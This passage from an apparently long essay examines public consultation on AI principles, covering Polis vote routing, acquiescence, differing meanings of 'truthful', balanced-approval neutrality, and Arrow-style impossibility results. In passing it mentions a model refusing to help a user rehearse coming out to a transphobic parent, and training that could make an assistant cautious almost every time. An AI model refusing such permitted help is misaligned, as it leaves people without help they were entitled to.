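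There are other ways to handle the gaps. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) proposes choosing which statements to show each person so that the missing votes do less damage, and mentions collaborative filtering as an alternative. But no method can be relied on to repair every kind of gap. The gaps on Polis aren't random, and in simulations for *Regularized k-POD* (2025), a paper on clustering incomplete data, every method did poorly on one pattern of votes that were not missing at random.

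Grossi finds virtually no research on which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. The closest thing to a test of Polis is Gelauff's regrouping of the final votes, which often changed the number of groups. The random starting point doesn't explain this, since changing it gave identical groups about 98% of the time. But Gelauff kept Polis's method of filling in missing votes, so the regrouping doesn't test how much that method affects the groups.

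Researchers could use Gelauff's collection to test directly how much error missing votes cause. In 48 of the conversations, there were so few statements that the typical participant voted on 93% of them. Researchers could delete 86% of these votes, following the pattern that routing produces, then run the analysis again and compare the new groups and scores with the originals.

Two studies have compared methods of choosing what to report. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Naveen Venkat, in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by one from Polis. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compared several methods on real data from Remesh and found clear trade-offs between them. A different method could have produced a different list from the same votes, though neither result means that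 the agreement on Polis is false.

### Groups that may not be camps

Polis always forms at least two groups, so the usual result of two can't show whether a public has real camps or one continuous range of opinion. This doesn't necessarily inflate the consensus score. If the software divided a united public arbitrarily, each group would have the same level of support for a statement, and the score would be the square of that level. In practice, the software divides people along their main disagreements, which lowers the score of any statement connected with those disagreements. But the forced division can exaggerate the importance of the result, because "both opinion groups agree" suggests that opposing camps were reconciled, even if the public was never divided.

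*Bridging Systems* (2023) leaves open whether to use separate groups or a continuous range. It also leaves open how software could distinguish deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. The distinction matters because support from both librarians and people who like fishing doesn't show that a principle bridges a deep divide.

A simple way to test whether Polis's groups reflect real camps of people who vote alike across statements would be to shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who cast them. Each statement would keep the same level of support, but a person's votes on different statements would no longer be related. If Polis found equally distinct groups in the shuffled votes, the original groups would be weak evidence of such camps.

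### Which statements people see

Polis shows people some statements much more often than others. For each statement *c*, Small and colleagues calculate:

priority(c) = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here *a* is the estimated share of people who agree with the statement, *p* is the estimated share who pass, and *N* is the number of votes so far. *E* is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, starting at 9, falling to 3 after ten votes and approaching 1. The chance that a person sees a statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements they could still see.

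When *E* is 0, a new statement has a priority of about 5.1. Ten agree votes raise it to 6.4, while ten disagree votes lower it to 0.05. Gelauff calculates that unanimous agreement gives a statement 121 times the priority of unanimous disagreement after ten votes, and 961 times after 30. Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagree votes do, so a statement that confuses its first few readers may hardly appear again.

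This raises the share of agree votes in the conversation as a whole, so participants may think people agree more than they do. It doesn't necessarily raise the support for any particular statement, since showing a statement to more people only measures its support more precisely. The larger risk is that a statement that would have been popular gets a few disagree votes early on and is then shown too rarely for its measured support to recover. Routing also hides shared opposition. If everyone opposed "The AI should help people spy on their partners", Polis would soon stop showing it.

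Routing can't be the only source of agreement on Polis, because the 2015 Uber consultation took place before Polis had routing. The routing formula was in use in 2023, although Anthropic's experiment ran on a modified version of the software. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal priority. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. If agreement was just as common in conversations from those months, routing probably contributes little.

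### Seeds, moderators and agreeable wording

Gelauff found that 29.4% of votes on the organisers' opening statements, or seed statements, were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. A majority agreed with 70% of the seed statements and 84% of the participants' own. The seed statements therefore made agreement look less common in these conversations, although one might expect organisers to choose statements that everybody likes. Seed statements can still determine which subjects come up.

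Moderation has the opposite effect, raising measured agreement. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had the same number of votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them, while disagreement was not clearly higher. Moderators therefore seem to have removed confusing statements more than controversial ones. If the same gap applied to the American experiment, average agreement across all submitted statements would have been about 7 points lower than across the quarter that moderators kept. This estimate is rough because many of the removed statements were duplicates.

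Polis also automatically records an agree vote from each statement's author. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their opinions of their own statements, and predicted disagreement in 18.5% of the cases with enough data. People may submit a statement to see how others react, or to provoke them. The extra vote has little effect among 139 votes but can mislead when there are only ten.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey says, which researchers call acquiescence. In Gelauff's data, at least a tenth of participants agreed with every statement they voted on in their first session. But a quarter of participants cast no more than six votes, so many of those who always agreed may have stopped early. Participants also took about 10% longer to vote against the majority than with it. If disagreeing takes more thought, hurried participants will do it less often.

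Reversing a statement's wording for half the participants would measure this tendency. Suppose 85% of those who see the original agree that an assistant should be cautious with medical advice, and 35% of those who see the reversed version agree that it shouldn't be. If nobody passes, the other 65% of the second group disagree, which implies that they favour caution. Averaging 85% and 65% gives 75%, a better estimate of support for caution than either alone.

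Anthropic's seed statements on individual liberty and the common good were nearly opposites. If participants had agreed with anything that sounded noble, both would have scored well, but neither did. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, may have added several points to support for pleasant-sounding statements, but participants were clearly willing to disagree.

### What people mean by "truthful"

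Even if 85% of people really support a sentence, they may interpret it differently. Before their conversations, the 1,500 participants in PRISM each wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary model how it should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, using a list of about 50 values. One researcher classified all the answers by hand, and another independently classified a tenth of them.

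Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by warmth and friendliness at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and keeping people safe at 21%. Most people who asked for truth used only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who went into more detail meant several different things by it. The right-hand column below shows what each idea might mean if a user asked whether a vaccine is safe.

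| What people asked for | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| All the available facts, from every side | Set out the evidence and the objections, and let the user decide |
| Reliable sources or expert consensus | Give the view of medical authorities, with citations |
| Scientific methods and fact-checking | Rely on peer-reviewed trials, whoever published them |
| Truths that are unpopular or politically incorrect | Include claims that experts reject, so as not to censor them |

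An assistant could give different answers depending on which of these ideas of truth it followed. In one PRISM conversation, a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines regarded the correct answers as propaganda. That user and the doctors who ran the vaccine trials could all have voted for "The AI should tell the truth."

The word "unbiased" has the same problem, which matters because objectivity was a main theme of the public's constitution. About 18% of PRISM participants opposed a model that is biased or pushes a point of view. When they named a specific bias, some complained of a white, male, Eurocentric viewpoint and others of a "woke/liberal" one. Both groups would vote for an unbiased assistant, but each might find the other's version biased.

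People disagreed more openly about some other qualities. Of the 15% who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't, while the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. One person objected to a model that had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. That person might consider a rule against hateful content sensible until it blocked the rehearsal.

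Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say the search for one aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". Their evidence doesn't fully support that claim. Participants wrote whatever came to mind, in about 40 words on average, so the half who didn't mention truth weren't rejecting it. PRISM participants rated factual accuracy very highly when asked about it directly. The low percentages of people who mentioned most other values are similarly weak evidence of disagreement.

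The study also doesn't report how many people held each idea of truth. Many of these ideas are compatible in ordinary cases, since an assistant can cite sources, describe a dispute and admit uncertainty in the same answer. Classifying the answers was also difficult. The two researchers' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two people working from the same list often disagree about which value an answer expresses, a developer should be careful about inferring a value from a click on "agree".

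People's choices can also differ from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found that nine of the 12 answers with factual claims contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These users may have valued truth highly but been unable to recognise the errors. A developer training on their choices would have rewarded false answers.

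### Whether the statements are values at all

Klingefjord and colleagues make a related objection to Anthropic's experiment. They list statements from the vote such as "The AI should be fun", "The AI should not give advice" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Some of these look like policies and others like goals or vague hopes, and they call them arbitrary comments. They ask whether we can assume that a person who votes for a statement holds a particular value, or the same value as others who voted for it.

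Klingefjord and colleagues say that values can guide training only if people can understand them, they are clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and there is some way to combine or reconcile them. "The AI should be fun" is easy to understand but a poor standard for judging behaviour, because it gives no guidance on, for example, whether a joke belongs in a letter of condolence. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria for choosing. For a user considering an abortion, "freedom" becomes the question of whether the assistant can encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Someone reading two answers could probably tell which one does that better.

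The objection holds for vague statements, but a statement doesn't have to be a value to be useful. "The AI should not give advice" is a policy, and people can easily check whether an answer follows it. But votes on it don't show people's reasons. One voter may support it for fear of bad medical advice and another because they dislike being told what to do, so they could disagree about whether the AI should help a user choose a sofa. A developer that wants to apply the policy only where people agree needs to ask them about specific cases like this.

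### Values too abstract to act on

People may be able to agree only on vague values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the more people a system has to satisfy, the fewer preferences they all share. If "human values" means only what every individual wants, then no values qualify, because people value conflicting things. Any values that did apply to everyone, such as justice or welfare, would be too abstract to serve as working objectives for an AI system.

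If each of 1,000 people independently rejected 1% of possible principles, the chance that a given principle was acceptable to all of them would be about 1 in 23,000. But Anthropic required only about 85% support, which a fairly specific principle can get. LaCroix's argument refutes the idea of aligning a model with all of humanity, but it doesn't show that most Americans have no specific views about chatbots in common.

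A weaker version of the argument is harder to reject. A developer that ranks statements by support will tend to select general ones, because support often falls as a proposal becomes more detailed. In the exercises on mental health, a complete policy won less support than sets of objectives. LaCroix also argues that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general and affects a wider range of people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was easier to align because its task is narrow and few people make competing demands on it. A consultation about one use of an assistant, such as homework help, may therefore find more specific agreement than one about assistants in general.

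Broad principles can still rule out some behavior. Models in the PRISM conversations invented book titles and attributed them to real authors. People who trust experts would object to that, and so would people who want to hear every side of a dispute or who think the experts are censoring the truth, because an invented title is untruthful by all of their definitions. "Be truthful" therefore has some shared content, even if people disagree about vaccines.

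LaCroix may be right that the most popular principles leave a lot undecided, but researchers or developers can measure how much each one settles. They could collect a few hundred answers from a model and ask people who endorse a principle which answers break it. The principle has a shared meaning where nearly all of them agree, and the cases where they split are left to the model or its developer.

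### A vote on political videos

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues showed 114 Americans GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the description with a chatbot and then with one another. They then voted on four options for how future models should handle such videos, which the researchers had drawn up from pilot studies.

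They also varied the voting system. In weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. In quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the tokens spent, so four tokens counted as two votes. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens, while in others a fifth of the participants held 80% of them. The table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option.

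| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, unequal tokens | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, unequal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give more specific facts | 43.0% | 32.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Analyse the speakers' emotions | 26.0% | 30.8% | 29.3% | 24.2% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15.2% | 21.9% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Keep the current model | 8.1% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 14.0% |

The options finished in the same order in all four groups, which suggests that the preference for facts didn't depend on one way of counting. The researchers conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but their clearest evidence is about how democratic the process felt to participants. Each group had only 27 to 30 people, so the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance.

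However, the discussions suggest that people meant different things when they asked for facts. One participant wanted the model to check whether the debaters were saying anything of substance and to cite sources. Another wanted false claims highlighted in red and true ones in green. A third wanted it to acknowledge that Donald Trump was not behaving as a good steward of the discussion, which some of Trump's supporters would not consider a neutral fact. All three could have voted for more specific facts, but their votes would not show whether the model should correct a candidate or only report what the candidate said.

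The study can't show much about agreement between the parties. Republicans seemed less keen than Democrats on more facts and keener on user feedback, but neither difference was statistically significant, and only about 25 participants were Republicans. The researchers also interviewed ten journalists, whose priorities differed from the public's. The journalists found the description accurate but thought it missed the conflict and drama of the debate. Discussing a real answer brought out these differences, but the final vote was again between general options. Nobody compared new descriptions written to follow the winning option.

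### Tests that would settle the matter

A fresh sample of 1,000 Americans could vote on the 75 finished principles from Anthropic's experiment, since the original participants never voted on that exact wording as a list. With 40 votes from each person, every principle would get about 530 votes, and the margin of error on 85% support would fall to about 3 percentage points. The software should choose principles at random, and some participants should see reversed versions. If most of the principles kept their support, missing votes and routing would no longer plausibly explain it. A separate team could also repeat the whole consultation with new seed statements and moderators. If similar principles got the most support, the original organisers' choices probably didn't matter much.

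The same people should then judge concrete answers. For each principle, researchers could write several requests, each with two competing answers, and ask participants which answer follows the principle better and which they would want the assistant to give. Asking both questions would separate people who interpret a principle differently from people who dislike what it requires. Suppose 90% of participants endorse a principle, but only 60% of those want the same answer in a particular case. Then 54% of all participants support both the principle and that way of applying it. Choices alone wouldn't be enough to identify shared values. Reward Basis Decomposition, for example, found a shared direction but didn't establish which value, if any, it represented.

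Finally, the voters should compare the trained models in a blind trial, with answers of similar length. Besides the public's model and the company's, the trial should include a third trained on statements that narrowly missed the cut-off, because people may like any fluent assistant, whatever its principles. If participants in both opinion groups chose the public's model over the third, the vote would have identified something they share. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the differences in measured support would have mattered little to them in practice.

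## Who counts as the public, and what becomes of values people do not share?

Another vote by 1,000 Americans could confirm what Americans agree on, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and people in at least 159 countries use Claude. A developer could instead ask its users, people worldwide, or the people its models affect most, and each group could produce a different list of principles.

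### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose a developer adopts any principle with at least 80% support, and 40% of the country's adults use its assistant. The developer is considering whether the assistant should remember earlier conversations, and whether it should label the messages it writes so that recipients know an AI wrote them.

| Principle | Users | Non-users | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember earlier conversations | 90% | 60% | 72% |
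| Label messages it has written | 75% | 95% | 87% |

If the developer asked only users, it would adopt the principle on memory and reject the one on labels. If it used a national survey, it would do the opposite. If it required 80% support from users and non-users separately, it would adopt neither principle.

The people most affected can be too few to change a national result. Suppose 5% of adults are looking for work, and 40% of them support a principle that assistants should rank job applicants for employers, compared with 88% of everyone else. Overall support is 85.6%, so the principle passes easily. The developer could ask only the people affected, but it would have to decide who they are, and an employer with 500 applications to read is affected too.

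Gabriel gives three reasons for seeking principles that people accept worldwide. An oppressive practice can have wide support within one country, decent societies come into conflict over what is right, and AI is hard to divide along national borders. But a worldwide vote could count either individuals or states. Counting individuals would give India and China together more than a third of the votes, while counting states would give Iceland as much weight as India.

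Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, draws on a workshop at UC Berkeley to discuss the practical limits of several ways to gather feedback. Dai wants to turn people's experiences of AI into evaluations that influence developers' decisions. Records of conversations show how users behave in real situations, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask study participants about both, but the more they control the situation, the less natural it becomes. Typical academic studies also pay at most $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and people at the workshop were unsure how this affects who takes part.

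Opinion polls have similar recruitment problems. Dai advises against trusting them beyond one significant figure, but thinks they can show large differences. For example, Claude users are generally positive about AI, while Americans as a whole are generally negative. A poll could therefore distinguish the 90% in the table from the 60%, but not 84% from 86%. Many statements in Anthropic's vote were about that close to the cut-off.

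Another option is to let anyone report a problem. This can reveal harms that no researcher thought to ask about, but the number of reports doesn't show how common a view is, because people choose whether to report. A job applicant who doesn't know that an AI rejected them won't report it.

### Consensus or majority

Group-aware consensus favours principles that every opinion group supports. The best argument for it is that no recognised group has to accept an assistant built on a principle that group strongly rejects. But an assistant still has to respond when someone asks about a disputed matter. If the public's list doesn't settle whether the assistant should give political opinions, that choice is left to the developer or to the model's behaviour. Requiring consensus can therefore leave the most disputed choices to the developer. It also lets a group that likes the assistant's current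 behaviour block a change that most people want.

Majority voting settles every yes-or-no question except a tie. Gabriel reports several arguments for it: voting may lead to better decisions, more people end up living under rules they have endorsed, and everyone's vote counts equally. However, the same people can lose every time. If one bloc has 60% of the population and another has 40%, the larger bloc wins every question on which they disagree. In politics, the minority can campaign and try again at the next election, but it can't do that when a developer surveys the public only once.

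### Representing groups in proportion

Proportional methods would give the smaller bloc a share of the result. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model can write new statements instead of choosing from a fixed list, and the procedure selects a small set that represents the population. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view can claim one statement, so a united bloc of 40 could claim two.

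This gives minorities a say without letting them block everyone else. But the five statements can contradict one another. If one calls for refusing a request and another calls for helping with it, an assistant can't follow both.

Training can also remove the proportions in people's preferences. Suppose people choose a cautious answer over a frank one 80% of the time. The usual reward model, fitted to these choices, scores the cautious answer about 1.39 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−1.39) is 0.8. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, and the assistant may end up cautious almost every time instead of 80% of the time. Proportional methods therefore seem better suited to describing the range of public opinion than to deciding what an assistant should do.

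### Equal approval from opposing sides

People who disagree about abortion may still agree on what makes a good answer to a question about it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes that an assistant should, by default, give the answer that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. The argument rests on equal respect for people and doesn't assume that their opinions are equally good.

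Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise and tested it. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap:

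|s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The frontier matters because a refusal that both sides dislike equally has a gap of zero, but it isn't on the frontier if another answer pleases both sides more.

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans are deeply divided and wrote 200 requests based on Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. They collected ordinary answers from five companies' models. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. 7,434 Americans stated their positions on four issues each and rated one answer per issue from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

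| GPT's answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, each side rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than one that argued its own case. Of the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. The drop was much larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

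Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, which Stray and colleagues describe as high approval. On their scale, 0.5 is the neutral midpoint and 0.75 means "agree", so a score just above 0.60 is only mildly favourable. Their results show that people will tolerate an answer that includes their opponents' case. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, the balanced answer scored at most 2% lower than a one-sided one.

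The researchers also applied PCA to participants' positions on the issues. The first component ran from liberal to conservative, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to it. This supports their decision to define the sides separately for each issue, and is a good reason not to rely on one pair of opinion groups for every principle.

Someone still has to decide which positions count as sides. The Center for Human-Compatible AI suggests including positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and estimates that a practical test could handle perhaps three to five groups. It acknowledges that someone could manipulate the result by making a fringe view look popular, and that treating sides equally can be unjust when one has much more power. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that complete neutrality is infeasible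 and not always desirable, but that developers should try to approximate it.

Equal approval works best when the assistant is explaining a dispute. If a user wants help with a campaign to remove a book from a school library, giving each side a paragraph doesn't settle whether the assistant should help.

### Letting communities shape their own models

Communities that disagree could each have their own model. In CIP's *Community Models*, members propose principles and vote on them through Polis, and group-aware consensus selects the constitution. For each question, the model consults the constitution, drafts an answer, then checks it against the principles and revises it. The community can therefore change how its model answers without training a new one.

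Three of the communities that tried this had specific needs. Sri Lankan journalists wanted technology policy explained in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted help with misinformation and religious and cultural norms. The Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms, wanted the model to recommend speaking to a lawyer before speaking to a parole officer. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what people tell them, so standard advice to seek support could put someone at risk in a way that a national panel would probably have missed.

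All three communities finished their constitutions, but people didn't use the resulting chatbots much. CIP found that people often stated abstract values before concrete needs, and that anyone using an assistant alone could get what they wanted by asking an ordinary model. It now thinks the method is more useful for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's triage system. This seems right, because pupils and patients need a collective say more when they can't easily choose another system.

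In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green similarly propose small local systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off. They want this Civic AI to complement work on aligning the most powerful models, not replace it, and acknowledge that making a system local doesn't prove that the community controls it.

The main objection to separate models is that they let communities avoid one another. The Center for Human-Compatible AI cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. Separate models could give each community the answer it prefers, but they wouldn't help the two sides understand their dispute. A model with users in both communities would still need a default answer.

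### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Choosing among three or more options creates a problem that better surveys can't remove. Suppose three people rank what an assistant should do when a user asks for its political opinion:

- Ana: give an opinion, present both sides, decline.
- Ben: present both sides, decline, give an opinion.
- Chloe: decline, give an opinion, present both sides.

Among three people, two would rather the assistant give an opinion than present both sides, two would rather it present both sides than decline to answer, and two would rather it decline than give an opinion. Whichever option the assistant chooses, a majority prefers another.

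Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet four reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more options. The rule must produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. No single person may dictate the result, and the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two.

Scoring rules avoid cycles by breaking the last condition. Suppose a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Three people vote like Ana and two like Ben, so presenting both sides gets 7 points and giving an opinion gets 6. If the two who voted like Ben then move "decline" from second place to last, giving an opinion rises to 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed which of these two answers they prefer.

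*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends this to cases where a developer sees only a sample of people's views on a sample of questions. With three or more options and no limits on the possible results, no method can meet all three of these conditions for every population, even with a very large sample: respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options, and reach a definite result whenever the public isn't evenly split. A second theorem, for questions whose answers depend on one another, shows that this problem arises only when the results the method may produce have a certain circular structure, so limiting those results can sometimes avoid the impossibility.

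Majority voting still works well on yes-or-no questions. Qiu proves that the sample's result will be close to the best for the whole population if the number of sampled votes is at least:

(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε controls the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and V measures how flexible the set of possible results is. Halving ε requires slightly more than four times as many votes. The proof leaves the constant *c* unspecified, so a developer can use the formula to see how the requirement grows, but not to determine whether 1,000 people are enough. Qiu proves a similar result for scoring rules.

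Polis avoids Arrow's problem on any single statement because people vote on each statement separately, but majorities on related statements can still contradict each other. Suppose three people vote. The first thinks that an assistant should answer every lawful request and that instructions for picking locks are lawful, so the assistant should provide them. The second accepts only the general rule, the third accepts only that the instructions are lawful, and both oppose providing them. A majority then supports the rule and a majority agrees that the instructions are lawful, but a majority also opposes providing them.

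Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply if preferences have enough structure. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives single-peaked preferences as one way around it. Suppose people are choosing how long a medical warning should be, and everyone likes a length less the further it is from their favourite. The median favourite then beats every other length in a majority vote. If people also care about an independent question, such as tone, majority preferences can form cycles again.

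Reddy writes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* that Mishra (2023) uses results by Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that training on human feedback can't achieve universal alignment. The argument is convincing if universal alignment means a rule that meets all of Arrow's and Sen's conditions for every possible public. But it doesn't show that every rule is equally unfair, or that a particular public can't reach a result most of its members accept.

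### Fair procedures and public values

Gabriel argues that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles, not to identify the true morality. No existing moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if one did, many reasonable people would remain unpersuaded, so building it into a powerful technology would impose some people's values on everyone else. People can instead agree on principles for a limited subject even if their reasons differ. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because they believe rights improve welfare.

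Rawls also suggested choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", as if we didn't know our own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people in that position would want AI to be safe and might want it to benefit the worst-off. Survey participants know whether they are rich or disabled, so their votes may partly reflect self-interest. A developer could ask them to imagine being someone else, but they might not be able to.

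A fair vote can still endorse something terrible, since many past injustices had wide support. For this reason, Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. Some rights may need protection even from a popular and well-run vote. Gabriel also notes that rights against harm have wide support but give limited guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support worldwide.

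Within one country, much of the necessary agreement may already exist. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, Nelson recommends starting with what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values. These are the values a society largely agrees on about what citizens are entitled to, what they owe one another and the state, and which principles governments should follow. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, over 90% supported freedom of speech, freedom of religion, gender equality and physical safety, and more than 80% supported privacy and access to health care.

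Nelson thinks such values change more slowly than opinions about a new technology, so they are a better starting point than polls on particular policies. They can set the agenda for public discussion but can't settle it, because people still disagree about how to apply them. Although more than nine in ten respondents supported free speech, Stray and colleagues included legal protection for hate speech among their 20 most divisive issues. Nelson accepts that such disagreements remain, and wants citizens to learn about the technology and discuss it before deciding what a value requires.

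### Whether public results bind developers

No major developer seems to have promised in advance to train a commercial model on whatever the public decides. Anthropic trained an experimental model on publicly chosen principles, and OpenAI adopted only some of the changes that its survey suggested. In an undated conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba told Audrey Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy, which is well short of a commitment to follow their decisions.

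Governments also invite opinions without agreeing to follow them. The Biden administration had officials consult the public about the risks and benefits of powerful AI models that anyone can download. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) examines how the officials responded and, judging by its title, found them unresponsive. Compliance is also voluntary under the safety standards that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

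Zhang (2024) argues in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board removed him showed who has the final say. If executives can prevail over a board with formal power, a survey panel has little chance of overruling them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of AI companies and governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing the questions, but the assembly would still need a way to make companies comply.

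A randomly selected public may also not last long enough to exert pressure. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation and random selection, and too little to publics that last. A union or a patients' group can keep objecting for years if a company ignores it, but a panel of 1,000 strangers usually breaks up when the survey ends.

In the United States, at least, the law may not be able to supply the missing authority. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) considers the documents that set out models' values the most effective place to influence alignment, but warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. Nelson instead suggests that states require AI companies to give communities and employees substantial representation on their boards. These board members could influence decisions long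 after a consultation ended, but they would speak for the public without asking it about each choice.

Developers have reasons to consult people without promising to obey them. The Second Life Project's advice about parole officers would be useful to any developer, whoever made the final decision. A developer has a duty not to follow a result that would endanger people, and a vote in one country is a weak basis for binding a product that people use worldwide. These reasons justify some exceptions to following the public's decisions, but they don't require a company to keep complete discretion.

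A developer could make a narrower promise. Before a consultation, it could state which questions it was willing to let the public settle, whom it would ask, how much support a result would need and its possible grounds for rejecting one. Afterwards, it could publish every result that met the threshold, with a reason for each one it rejected. The developer would still make the final decision, but outsiders could see how often it overruled the public and whether it had kept to its stated grounds.
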